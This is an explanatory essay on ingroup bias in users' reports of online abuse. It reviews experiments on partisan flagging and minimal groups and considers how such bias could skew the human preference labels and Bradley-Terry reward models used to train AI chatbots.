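# Ingroup bias in user reporting and what it predicts about human feedback for AI

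## Background: flags, preference labels, reward models and group bias

Ingroup bias is the tendency to treat one's own group more favourably than another in otherwise equal cases. Social media users show it when they flag abusive posts against their own side more often than equally harsh posts against a rival side. Companies that build AI systems also collect human judgements, to train the systems and to notice when they misbehave. The people who supply those judgements have parties, religions and nationalities, so the same bias could affect the systems. How much it affects them depends on what the companies ask people to judge and how they use the answers.

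Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about politicians, and the developer has the model write two answers. One mocks Democrats and the other mocks Republicans, and they are about equally funny and equally rude. A rater, someone paid to judge AI outputs or other text under written instructions, has to pick the better answer. This rater votes Democratic. Without ingroup bias, the rater would be equally likely to pick either joke. If the rater reacts as people do when they report posts, the joke about Democrats will seem slightly nastier, and the rater will be more likely to pick the one about Republicans. If the rater pool (everyone whose judgements the developer combines into one dataset) has many more Democrats than Republicans, tens of thousands of such choices could make the model more likely to mock Republicans than Democrats.

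The rater in this example produced a preference label, a record of which of two AI answers to the same prompt the rater judged better. The two jokes are a mixed pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt that differ on the feature in question, which here is the party they mock. A flag is a report that one piece of content breaks a rule or is harmful, made without comparing it to other content. A rating also applies to a single item but places it on a scale, such as 1 to 7.

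Researchers can measure ingroup bias in flags as flagging asymmetry, the difference between how often people flag content aimed at their ingroup (the group they identify with) and how often they flag matched content aimed at an outgroup (a group they do not belong to). If Democrats flag 40% of a set of insults to Democrats, and 30% of the same insults with "Republicans" swapped in, the asymmetry is ten percentage points.

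AI developers collect flags as well as preference labels. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists both "response preference feedback", which comes from comparing outputs in pairs, and "rule violation feedback", which comes from scoring how far one output breaks a set of rules. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters at OpenAI provide both. The raters ranked outputs against each other, rated the quality of individual outputs from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. A "yes" to that question is a flag. The team had earlier asked whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the text.

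### How judgements become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. OpenAI used a three-stage recipe to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues, who ran the project, published the details, and Lambert (2025) treats the recipe as canonical in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

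The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 preference labels and nine yield 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any AI answer a numerical score, with higher scores for the kinds of answers that raters prefer.

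The last stage needs no new human labels. The chatbot answers a third set of prompts (31,000), and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the first-stage model.

A few dozen people thus stood in for everyone who would use the system. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They screened labellers for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. Even so, raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Group bias may explain some of this disagreement, but differences of taste, carelessness and unclear prompts would produce disagreement too. Party loyalty was also irrelevant to most prompts.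 Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story about a bear at the beach, and controversial topics came up only occasionally.

RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. In Lambert's account, developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and they have moved from human data towards synthetic data and AI feedback. Some skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on preference pairs. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. No program can check the tone of a political joke, for example, so the developer still has to get that judgement from people, or from an AI model that stands in for them.

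### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, reward models commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the method to models that predict how an environment changes, also gives the formula as e^r(y) divided by the sum of e^r(y) and e^r(y′).

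If the reward model scores one joke 1.5 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first joke 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the gap is 2. As Ouyang and colleagues note, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. So if 70 of 100 raters pick the first joke, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

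Fitting adjusts the reward model to make its average penalty for bad predictions as small as possible. For each pair in the data, the penalty is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the first joke scores 1.5 and the second scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked the first and 1.31 when the rater picked the second. Some developers also let raters declare a tie. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions this option, and *RENEW* records a tie as 0.5, halfway between the two choices.

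A reward model of this kind makes predictions from the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose the average score of the answers that the contractors had written. The model has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, whereas flagging something marks it as unacceptable. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes learning from relative feedback, rather than from an absolute reward, as the central principle of RLHF.

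The formula also assumes that one true score lies behind everybody's choices. *RLHF Workflow* defends this as a useful approximation that may not capture the full complexity of human preference. It may be a poor approximation for the two jokes, because Democrats and Republicans may well rank them in opposite orders, while the reward model gives each joke a single score for both groups. The labels also don't record the rater's reasons. Choosing a joke because it is funnier produces the same label as choosing it because it spares one's own party, so a consistent bias in the labels becomes part of the score.

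### Flags, buttons and paid labels compared

Platform flags, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in AI products, and paid preference labels are all human judgements of text, but people give them under very different conditions.

| | Platform flags | Feedback buttons in AI products | Paid preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the item? | The user, from whatever the feed shows | The user, from their own conversations | The developer or its contractor |
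| Is judging voluntary? | Yes | Yes | No, it is the job, though raters can sometimes skip unclear prompts |
| Does the person see an alternative? | No | Usually not, though a product may sometimes show two answers | Yes, at least one |
| What instructions apply? | The platform's rules, often as a short menu of reasons | Few or none | Written guidelines, often with training |
| Who wrote the prompt? | There is none; another user wrote the post | The person who judges | Customers, raters or the developer |

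The most important difference between flags and paid preference labels is probably who picks the item. A platform user who mainly flags attacks on Democrats may judge those attacks more harshly, or may just notice them more and scroll past the rest. Paid raters have to judge the items they are given, so if their labels on well-matched pairs show a lean, it comes from how they judge.

A preference label also depends on the alternative shown. Someone who finds two jokes mildly distasteful would flag neither, but a rater has to choose between them, and a slight bias toward one's own group is enough to decide a close pair. The same bias changes a flag only when the content is already near that person's threshold for reporting. A small bias could therefore show up in labels but not in flags. The reverse could also happen, because a large difference in quality between two answers will outweigh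 a modest preference for one's own group.

### Social identity and the minimal group experiments

One school of social psychology explained hostility between groups by real conflicts of interest, such as competition for wealth or power. The psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people discriminate against another group. His 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, reported that dividing people into groups seems to be enough.

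Psychologists call the procedure the minimal group paradigm. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant their group, such as "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants believed their answers had determined their group, but the assignment was random. No participant knew which group anyone else was in.

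Next, each boy divided rewards between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give anything to himself, as a textbook from Lumen Learning points out, so personal greed cannot explain the results. He chose from tables of paired amounts that made him trade one aim against another. In an invented example, one option gives 14 points to a boy in his own group and 16 to a boy in the other, while another option gives them 8 and 4. The first option gives both boys more and is closer to equal, but only the second puts the boy from his own group ahead.

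The participants favoured their own group. Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that the participants cared more about leading the other group than about their own group's total. Fairness also influenced their choices. Billig and Tajfel (1973) found that participants still favoured their own group when told that they had been grouped at random.

Critics suspected that participants favoured their own group only because the mention of groups suggested that the experimenters wanted them to. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. They added that even if the critics were right, this would not explain why people respond to that cue so much more readily than to cues to cooperate or share evenly. The dispute matters for AI labelling because a developer's guidelines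 can discourage labellers from favouring their own group. In the research that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues review, emphasizing egalitarian values reduced the bias, and priming people with loyalty or competition increased it.

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory on these experiments. They argued that part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups, which they judge by comparison with other groups. Favouring the ingroup is a way to make it compare well. Hornsey (2008) finds it paradoxical that a theory so concerned with social context came from a procedure that strips context away.

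This also suggests when to expect the bias. People must identify with the group, the situation must allow a comparison that matters to them, and the other group must be a relevant rival. In one of Turner's experiments, groups of three students discussed an issue and then rated the groups' work. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence was important for them, showed more bias than science students, who did not. The students' task resembles a rater's more than handing out points does, because they were evaluating a performance. A request to summarise a play meets none of these conditions, but a joke about a committed voter's party probably meets all three, and a mixed pair even supplies the comparison.

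However, people do not always favour their own group. Tajfel and Turner discuss older research in which members of subordinate groups, such as Black Americans and French Canadians, often disparaged their own group and viewed the dominant one favourably. They also discuss newer research in which this pattern had begun to reverse. A developer who knows only a rater's group therefore cannot assume that the rater favours it.

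### How large the bias is, and whether it is favour or harm

Meta-analysis, which statistically pools many experiments, shows that people cooperate more with ingroup members than with outgroup members. The effect is small to medium (d = 0.32), meaning that average cooperation differs by 0.32 standard deviations between the two cases. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person facing an ingroup member will be more cooperative than a random person facing an outgroup member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

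The effect is larger in games where each person's payoff depends on what the other does (d = 0.42) than in games where one person decides what another gets (d = 0.19). A rater's situation is closer to the second kind, because nobody who benefits from a label can return the favour. But political parties mean more to people than most laboratory groups do.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found ingroup bias in every country they studied. They sorted 1,850 participants into minimal groups and had them choose repeatedly between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the ingroup. This odds ratio (the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other) is larger than the ratio of the two rates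 when events are common. Under a second model in the same paper, with an odds ratio of 4.82, a typical participant would choose generously about 57% of the time with ingroup members and 22% of the time with outgroup members, or 2.6 times as often with the ingroup.

The effect is still large, perhaps because Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup first had participants compete against an outgroup member for a bonus. It varied a good deal between countries. Favouritism was stronger where government was less effective and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in more individualistic societies, so an estimate from one country's raters may not apply to another's. Participants who were more generous in general also discriminated more, which suggests that hiring considerate people would not be enough to remove the bias.

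Favouring one's own group is different from harming another, and the pooled cooperation experiments suggest that favour is the main cause of the gap. Telling the two apart in flagging data requires a neutral baseline. Suppose Democrats flag 30% of insults aimed at a group with no party ties. If they flag 40% of the same insults when aimed at Democrats and 30% when aimed at Republicans, they are giving their own side extra protection. If they flag 30% and 20% respectively, they are withholding ordinary protection from the other side. The flagging asymmetry is ten points in both cases. A preference label on a mixed pair cannot separate favour from harm, because it records only which answer the rater preferred.

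Flags and preference labels also differ in that a flag is a penalty, while a preference label picks a winner. This difference is a weak basis for predicting stronger bias in labels than in flags. Some psychologists have proposed that people discriminate more when they distribute rewards than when they distribute fines, but Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that few studies confirm this and others find no such pattern.

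### Author, target and stance

A reader can connect a text with a group through its author, its target or its stance. The target is the group the text is about or attacks, and the stance is the side it takes on a disputed question. On social media, all three are often visible together. For example, a Democrat who flags a Republican's post attacking Democrats over gun control may be reacting to the author's party, the attack, or the position on guns.

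The minimal group experiments most closely resemble the author case, since the participants were favouring people. An AI model has no obvious group. A rater may suspect it of leaning left or right, or dislike the company behind it, but the two answers in a comparison usually come from the same developer, so this should count against both about equally. That leaves target and stance, which can differ between the two answers. They often go together, as when a joke that mocks Republicans seems to side with Democrats. But an answer that argues politely for lower taxes and names no party has a stance and no target, and a crude remark about Republican voters may target them without taking a position on any policy.

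Sharing a stance on an issue can be enough to produce ingroup bias. In *We're tolerant and they're prejudiced*, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage rated both camps on twelve evaluative items. Supporters gave their own camp an average of 4.77 and opponents 3.03, while opponents gave their own camp 4.69 and supporters 3.20. This is a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology (a partial η² of 0.49, accounting for about half of the variation that other factors leave unexplained). However, the participants were judging people, whereas AI raters judge texts. People also take a side because they think it is right, so some of their low opinion of the other camp is ordinary disagreement rather than group bias.

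Disagreement of this kind makes bias much harder to establish for stance than for target. A researcher can test for bias by target by swapping one party's name for the other's in an insult and leaving every other word alone. This doesn't work for stance, because an argument for gun control and an argument against it have to give different reasons, and a rater who prefers one may have found it the better argument.

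## Experiments on reporting abuse of one's own side and the other side

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) ran this kind of name swap in five experiments, reported in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*. They preregistered each one, meaning they filed their predictions and analysis plans in advance. Royal Society Open Science accepted the paper in June 2026. Earlier research had found political bias in how people flag misinformation. Enock and colleagues describe their results as the first systematic experimental evidence of ingroup bias in reports of hate and abuse.

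### The flagging task

For each experiment, Enock and colleagues recruited 340 US adults through Prolific, a site where people take part in research, and paid them about £9 an hour. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check, which left between 310 and 320 people, about half from each side of a dispute. The sides were Democrats and Republicans in one experiment, supporters and opponents of vaccination in another, people who do and don't believe in human-made climate change in a third, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights in two more.

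Participants read a short news article about the dispute, then scrolled through mock reader comments, each with a flag icon below it. The researchers asked them to flag any comment that they found offensive and would typically want to report in daily life. Of the comments, 24 were abusive, 24 were mildly critical, and a few were neutral fillers. The researchers adapted the abusive ones from real posts. One called a party's voters "detestable rats from hell", and another called for hanging its supporters. A typical critical comment complained that the party focuses on the wrong issues. Only the name of the target changed between versions.

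In the abortion experiments, the abuse targeted women who either supported or opposed abortion rights. The researchers reworded some of it to resemble common misogynistic posts, including threats of sexual assault.

In four of the experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side. A Democrat, for example, saw either 48 comments about Democrats or the same 48 about Republicans. In the second abortion experiment, everyone saw 24 comments about each side in a single feed. Each comment was aimed at supporters of abortion rights for half of the participants and at opponents for the other half, so both sides received the same abuse across the whole sample.

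### Flagging rates and the headline figure

Participants distinguished abuse from criticism. Depending on the experiment, they flagged between 47% and 60% of the abusive comments and at most 3.5% of the critical ones. In all five experiments, they flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side than of the abuse aimed at the other side.

| Experiment | Abuse of ingroup flagged | Abuse of outgroup flagged | Flagging asymmetry (points) | Increase in rate | Increase in odds |
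|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 50.5% | 43.8% | 6.7 | 15% | 31% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 5.9 | 12% | 27% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 7.9 | 16% | 37% |
| Abortion, one target per feed | 65.4% | 53.7% | 11.7 | 22% | 63% |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 3.8 | 7% | 17% |

In the paper's abstract, participants are "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their ingroup. These percentages are increases in odds. In the abortion experiment with one target per feed, participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse of their own side (odds of 65.4 to 34.6, or 1.89) and 53.7% of the abuse of the other side (odds of 53.7 to 46.3, or 1.16). The ratio of these odds is 1.63, hence the 63%. The flagging rate itself was only 22% higher for abuse of their own side. The average participant flagged about 16 of 24 abusive comments about the ingroup and about 13 of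 24 about the outgroup.

The paper also contains larger odds ratios, between 1.51 and 3.25, from regression models that combine abuse with criticism. Enock and colleagues warn that very low base rates can inflate such figures. The warning applies here because hardly anyone flagged mild criticism. In the climate experiment, for instance, the model's odds ratio was 1.90 for abuse and 5.56 for criticism.

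In the abortion experiment with one target per feed, participants flagged 5% of the mild criticism of their own side and 0.98% of the same criticism of the other side. Because these flags were rare, the gap is only four percentage points, about a third of the gap for abuse, even though the odds ratio is 5.3. Which measure matters depends on what a platform or developer does with the flags. Suppose each side receives 1,000 critical comments and 100 abusive ones. At these rates, a side's own members would flag about 40 more of the critical comments about it than their opponents would, and about 12 more of the abusive ones, so most of the extra flags would be on acceptable speech.

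### Uneven results between groups

The bias was stronger in some groups than in others. In the party experiment, Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse of Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse of Democrats, while Democrats flagged 46.1% of the abuse of Democrats and 45.6% of the abuse of Republicans. Republicans also flagged 3.7% of the criticism of their own party and 0.3% of the criticism of Democrats, while Democrats flagged less than 1% of each.

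Enock and colleagues conclude that only Republicans showed the bias, but the four rates for abuse are also consistent with both parties showing it equally. Suppose that members of both parties flag abuse of their own party 6.8 points more often, and that everyone flags abuse of Republicans 6.3 points more often than abuse of Democrats. Republicans would then show a gap of 6.8 + 6.3 = 13.1 points and Democrats a gap of 6.8 − 6.3 = 0.5 points, exactly as observed. An experiment with two groups and two targets cannot distinguish between these explanations. Abuse of Republicans might have seemed worse to everyone because of the news article or events at the time, both of which Enock and colleagues mention as possible influences. The wording may also have mattered, since two of the abusive comments in the published list call the target "lefties" even when the target is Republicans.

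The other experiments give little reason to think that one political side is generally more biased. In the regression for the vaccination experiment, supporters of vaccination showed bias in flagging criticism but not abuse. Among opponents, the evidence of bias was borderline significant for abuse and weaker for criticism. Believers and non-believers in climate change both favoured their own side. In the abortion experiment with both targets in one feed, supporters of abortion rights flagged 63.1% of the abuse of their own side and 56.8% of the abuse of the other. Opponents flagged 57.7% and 56.4%, but they flagged criticism of their own side about twice as often as criticism of the other (6.9% and 3.4%). Each combination of party and target had only about 80 people, so the estimates for single groups are much less certain than the overall result.

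Showing both targets together reduced the asymmetry from 11.7 points to 3.8. Participants flagged less abuse of their own side and more abuse of the other side than in the earlier abortion experiment. Enock and colleagues suggest that the mixed feed reminded people that both sides suffer abuse. They also suggest that professional moderators may be less biased than ordinary users because they see attacks on many groups. Participants may also have noticed that they were favouring one side and corrected themselves, or guessed what the researchers were studying. The two experiments used separate samples, so some of the reduction could be due to chance.

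A rater who compares two jokes about rival parties sees both targets at once, as participants did in the mixed feed. If the mixed feed made people more even-handed, comparing the jokes might do the same. But participants could treat both sides equally by flagging both comments or neither, whereas the rater has to choose one joke.

### Limits of the experiments

Participants read the feed on a plain survey page with no usernames, profile pictures or like counts, and without the distractions of a real platform. They were paid, and the instructions repeatedly mentioned flagging. People report much less of what they see in everyday use, so the 50–60% flagging rates are a poor guide to rates on real platforms. It is unknown whether the asymmetry also depends on the instructions.

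Some evidence suggests that instructions change reporting. In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content* (2024), Vahed, Goanta and colleagues showed images to 294 social media users in the European Union and told half of them that they were content moderators responsible for identifying inappropriate content. The role changed how they reported images but not how long they wanted to ban the people who posted them. Reporting therefore depends partly on whether people think it is their job, regardless of how much punishment they think a post deserves.

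Enock and colleagues also did not measure how strongly participants identified with their group. They sorted people by a single question, so a lifelong party activist and someone who leans slightly towards the party counted the same. The experiments therefore cannot test social identity theory's prediction that the activist would show more bias. They also included no abuse of a group outside the dispute, so there is no neutral baseline for telling whether participants favoured their own group or disadvantaged the other.

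The participants were American, and the samples were not designed to be nationally representative. The first three experiments used nearly the same 48 comments, and the regression models accounted for differences between participants but not between comments. The bias clearly appears in several disputes, but there is less evidence about how it varies with the wording of the abuse.

### A lower bar, or abuse that looks worse

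People might flag more abuse aimed at their own side because they recognise it better, or because they are more willing to flag anything said against their side. Psychologists can test both explanations with signal detection theory, which they use to study yes-or-no judgements.

In the standard model, each comment strikes the reader as more or less severe, and the reader flags it if that impression passes a certain bar. Impressions of criticism follow a bell curve. Impressions of abuse follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. Psychologists call the distance between the two centres discrimination, or d′, and measure it in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centres. A higher criterion means that the reader is more reluctant to flag. Two rates are enough to calculate both:

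d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of abuse people flag, and F is the share of criticism they flag. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

The figures below are a rough calculation from the average rates in Enock and colleagues' abortion experiment with one target per feed. The researchers did not do this analysis.

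| | Ingroup target | Outgroup target |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse flagged, H | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| Criticism flagged, F | 5.0% | 0.98% |
| z(H) | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −2.33 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Criterion, c | 0.62 | 1.12 |

On these figures, people applied a lower bar for flagging comments about their own side, and they were no better at telling abuse from criticism. If they had been better at recognizing abuse of their own side, they would have flagged more abuse without flagging more criticism, but they flagged criticism of their own side five times as often as criticism of the other side. For the feed with both targets, the same calculation gives criteria of 0.72 for the ingroup and 0.90 for the outgroup, so the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18. Discrimination is about 2.0 for the ingroup and 2.1 for the outgroup.

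The apparent drop in discrimination for ingroup targets, from 2.4 to 2.0, is much less certain than the difference in the criterion. The 0.98% rate for outgroup targets amounts to about one flagged critical comment for every four participants. If it had been 2%, discrimination for the outgroup would have been 2.1 instead of 2.4, and the criterion would still have been 0.98. Because these rates are averages, a few participants who flagged almost everything could account for much of the 5%.

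The calculation also does not show whether people have a lower bar for flagging comments about their own side or see those comments as more severe. Suppose people use the same bar for both sides, but mild criticism seems 0.69 standard deviations more severe to them when it targets the ingroup, and abuse seems 0.30 standard deviations more severe. The model then produces exactly the same four flagging rates. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to ask people how severe the comments seem, as well as whether they would flag them.

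Raters who choose between two answers don't have to decide whether either one is bad enough to report. A bias that affects only that decision may therefore have little effect on preference labels. But if attacks on a rater's own side seem nastier to the rater, that impression will probably affect the choice.

### Changing the author instead of the target

Enock and colleagues varied whom the comments attacked but didn't show who wrote them, whereas Feezell, Conroy and colleagues varied the author in *Who Gets Flagged?* (2023). In July 2021 they showed four small mock Twitter feeds to 2,500 members of a US survey panel and asked which posts, if any, they would report for violating community standards. Each feed contained one inflammatory post. One told a member of Congress to "burn in hell", another endorsed torturing terrorists, another called all police officers racist, and another said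 the country would be better off if Antifa activists were dead.

Feezell and colleagues used a name and photograph to present a post's author as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. A control version did not identify the author. The researchers expected people to report posts by women and Black authors more often, and posts by authors of their own race or gender less often. They found no significant support for either prediction.

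The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of groups, so they don't establish that people care about the target of abuse and not its author. Feezell and colleagues did not test whether Democrats are more lenient towards posts by Democrats. The stock photographs they used may have differed in other ways, such as how friendly the expressions were. Their posts were harsh but written to stay within the platforms' rules, so the results may not extend to the most extreme abuse.

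Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report all four posts, including the one that called every police officer racist, though the researchers had not set out to test for a party difference. If people reported only to protect their political allies, Republicans would probably have reported that post more. Democrats in this sample seem to have been more willing to report inflammatory posts in general, which is different from a bias towards their own side.

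### Headlines that people know are false

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, designed an experiment to separate a general readiness to report from a bias towards one's own party. They considered three reasons why Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing false stories from social media. A fact gap means that partisans disagree about what is true. A preference gap means that they agree a story is false but differ in their values about whether platforms should remove false stories at all. Party promotion means wanting to keep a false story online because it helps one's own party, or to remove it because it helps the other.

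In a survey of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021, each person saw two political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, along with a statement that independent fact-checkers had found the headline false. A headline that suited one party usually attacked a politician from the other. One, for example, accused Joe Biden of breaking his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

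The preference gap was the largest effect. Democrats wanted the platform to remove 69% of the false headlines, and Republicans 34%. Democrats would have reported 49% as harmful, and Republicans 27%. Appel and colleagues found that even among people who agreed a headline was false, Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

Party promotion was smaller and appeared only among Democrats. They were 13 percentage points less likely to report a headline as harmful if it suited their own party, and 11 points less likely to want it removed. Republicans treated headlines the same regardless of which party they suited.

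This reverses the pattern in Enock and colleagues' party experiment, where Republicans had a gap of 13 points and Democrats had almost none. But averaging the two parties' gaps gives an asymmetry of about 6 or 7 points in each experiment. Both results are also ambiguous in the same way, because members of both parties may have considered false attacks on Democrats more harmful in 2021, and abuse of Republicans more harmful in 2023. The average is therefore a better guide to the size of the bias than either party's figure, and a developer should be wary of assuming that only one party's members are biased.

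The fact gap persisted even though people were warned that the headlines were false. They still rated about 20% of them as accurate. Democrats believed 25% of the headlines that suited their own party and 11% of those that suited Republicans, while Republicans believed 32% of the headlines that suited their own party and 21% of those that suited Democrats. Appel and colleagues estimated that, among Democrats, these beliefs could explain 62% of the effect of party promotion on wanting headlines removed, but only 32% of its effect on reporting them as harmful.

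These percentages assume that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed. The main conclusion held up in checks that relaxed this assumption considerably. But calling the remainder "party promotion" suggests that people act strategically, and the evidence for that is weaker. The experiment controlled for perceived accuracy but not for perceived harm. A Democrat may accept that two headlines are equally false and still sincerely think that the one about a Democrat will do more harm.

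### Explanations for the bias

In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 people in the United States and Germany eight imitation social media posts each and asked how hateful they were. Participants rated attacks 10 points more hateful on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 3 to 16) when they shared the target's political ideology but not the author's. For comparison, posts expressing extreme violence scored 42 points higher than posts expressing moderate discrimination. The effect of shared ideology was clearest in the United States. In Germany it was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

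These ratings support the idea that people really do see attacks on their own side as worse. However, the 10 points combine the effects of target and author, so the effect of the target alone may be smaller. Some people may also exaggerate how hateful a post is to support their side. Munzert and colleagues found no comparable bias by gender, which fits Feezell and colleagues' null result. Political identity may bias these judgements more than race or gender does, although neither study compared political and racial bias directly.

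Other researchers have found less partisan favouritism. In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon and colleagues had Americans decide what to do about accounts that posted hate speech against different groups. Democrats and Republicans both prioritised removing attacks on Black and Jewish people over attacks on white people. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries the same dehumanising post, aimed at someone because of their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Support for deleting the post or suspending the account was 74%, 69% and 72% respectively. Respondents' values mattered more than the target's identity. In every country, people who put preventing harm above free speech were more likely to want the post or its author removed.

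These results are compatible with those of Enock and colleagues, because neither study compared rival political camps as targets. Theocharis and colleagues also did not compare respondents who belonged to the attacked group with those who did not. Still, their results suggest that the bias is modest compared with the effects of the wording and of people's general views about moderation. Enock and colleagues' data also support this, since participants flagged more than 40% of the abuse of the other side in every experiment and almost none of the criticism of either side.

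Moral principles can also make people treat targets differently. In *Expression at the edge*, Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026) gave 3,065 US college students statements that differed only in their target. Students were more willing to punish statements targeting Black, Jewish, Muslim or transgender people than those targeting white people. In *What Makes College Students Support Disciplinary Action for Objectionable Speech?*, Reissman adds that students thought the statements about minorities were more likely to cause harm. About two-thirds of the students believed that historically marginalised groups should receive extra protection.

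A student who holds that principle and applies it to every minority is not showing ingroup bias. Group membership and principle can still be hard to separate, because people may adopt principles that protect their own group. Enock and colleagues' design partly addresses this problem. If everyone holds a principle that gives one target extra protection, both the target's supporters and its opponents will flag more abuse of that target, so the principle cannot by itself produce an average preference for the ingroup. A principle that only one side holds could produce such a preference.

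Economic games test whether people will pay to defend members of their own group. In the third-party punishment game, as *Group Membership Modulates the Neural Circuitry Underlying Third Party Punishment* describes it, player A decides how much money to share with player B, who has to accept the offer. Player C watches and can spend some of their own money to punish A for being unfair. Flagging abuse of someone else is similar, since the person flagging is not the target and spends a little effort to have the offender dealt with.

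Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), in *Parochial altruism in humans*, found that punishers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from another group, whatever group the offender belonged to. This is the closest match to the flagging experiments, because punishment depended on the victim's group. It also suggests that the asymmetry can persist when acting on it costs something, whereas a click in a survey takes almost no effort.

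Fear may be part of the reason. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (2026) discusses the deterrence hypothesis, which holds that bystanders use an offence to judge whether the offender might harm them next. On this hypothesis, people who see an outsider harm a member of their own group punish more harshly because they have more reason to feel at risk. If so, the bias in flagging should be larger for threats of violence than for insults. Enock and colleagues used both kinds of abuse and published their raw data, so other researchers could check this. Fear also gives little reason to expect bias in preference labels, because a chatbot's joke threatens the rater much less than a stranger's call for violence does.

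The offender's group can also matter. In *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (2024), participants were more likely to punish outgroup members than neutral people. They were also somewhat more likely to punish neutral people than ingroup members, but not significantly so. The bias looked more like hostility to the outgroup than favour towards the ingroup, the opposite of what the pooled cooperation experiments suggest. The researchers caution that participants may have seen the outgroup members' behaviour as a worse violation, and that very low punishment of fair offers may have hidden some favour towards the ingroup. *Impact of Social Identity Complexity in Unfair Events on Intergroup Bias* (2023) notes that psychologists still dispute whether favour and hostility occur together.

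Sometimes people judge their own group's offenders more harshly, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Social identity theorists see it as another way to protect the group's image, by condemning members who make it look bad. *The black sheep effect* (2019) describes several examples. In one experiment, people rated defectors to a rival more negatively when the defectors came from their own team. In another, people punished unfair bargaining more harshly when the offender belonged to their own group.

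The effect is less consistent in behaviour than in opinions. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015), 52 students played a competitive game in groups of four, in which some players behaved aggressively. The students rated aggressive players from their own group more negatively but did not retaliate against them more. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, 2026) found that people judged ingroup members who broke COVID-19 rules more harshly than those who followed them. It found no evidence that social identity or the level of threat affected these judgements, which does not fit well with the explanation based on protecting the group's image.

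The black sheep effect depends on who committed the offence, so it does not contradict a bias based on who was targeted. A Republican could flag abuse of Republicans more readily than abuse of Democrats and still be especially annoyed by a fellow Republican who abuses Democrats. Enock and colleagues' comments had no named authors, which gave participants little reason to feel embarrassed by someone on their own side. On a real platform, where the author's politics are often visible, that embarrassment could lead people to flag more abuse of the other side, which would reduce the asymmetry. However, the students in Rullo and colleagues' experiment thought worse of their own group's offenders but did not act on it.

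## Who reports, what they look at, and when unequal counts are not bias

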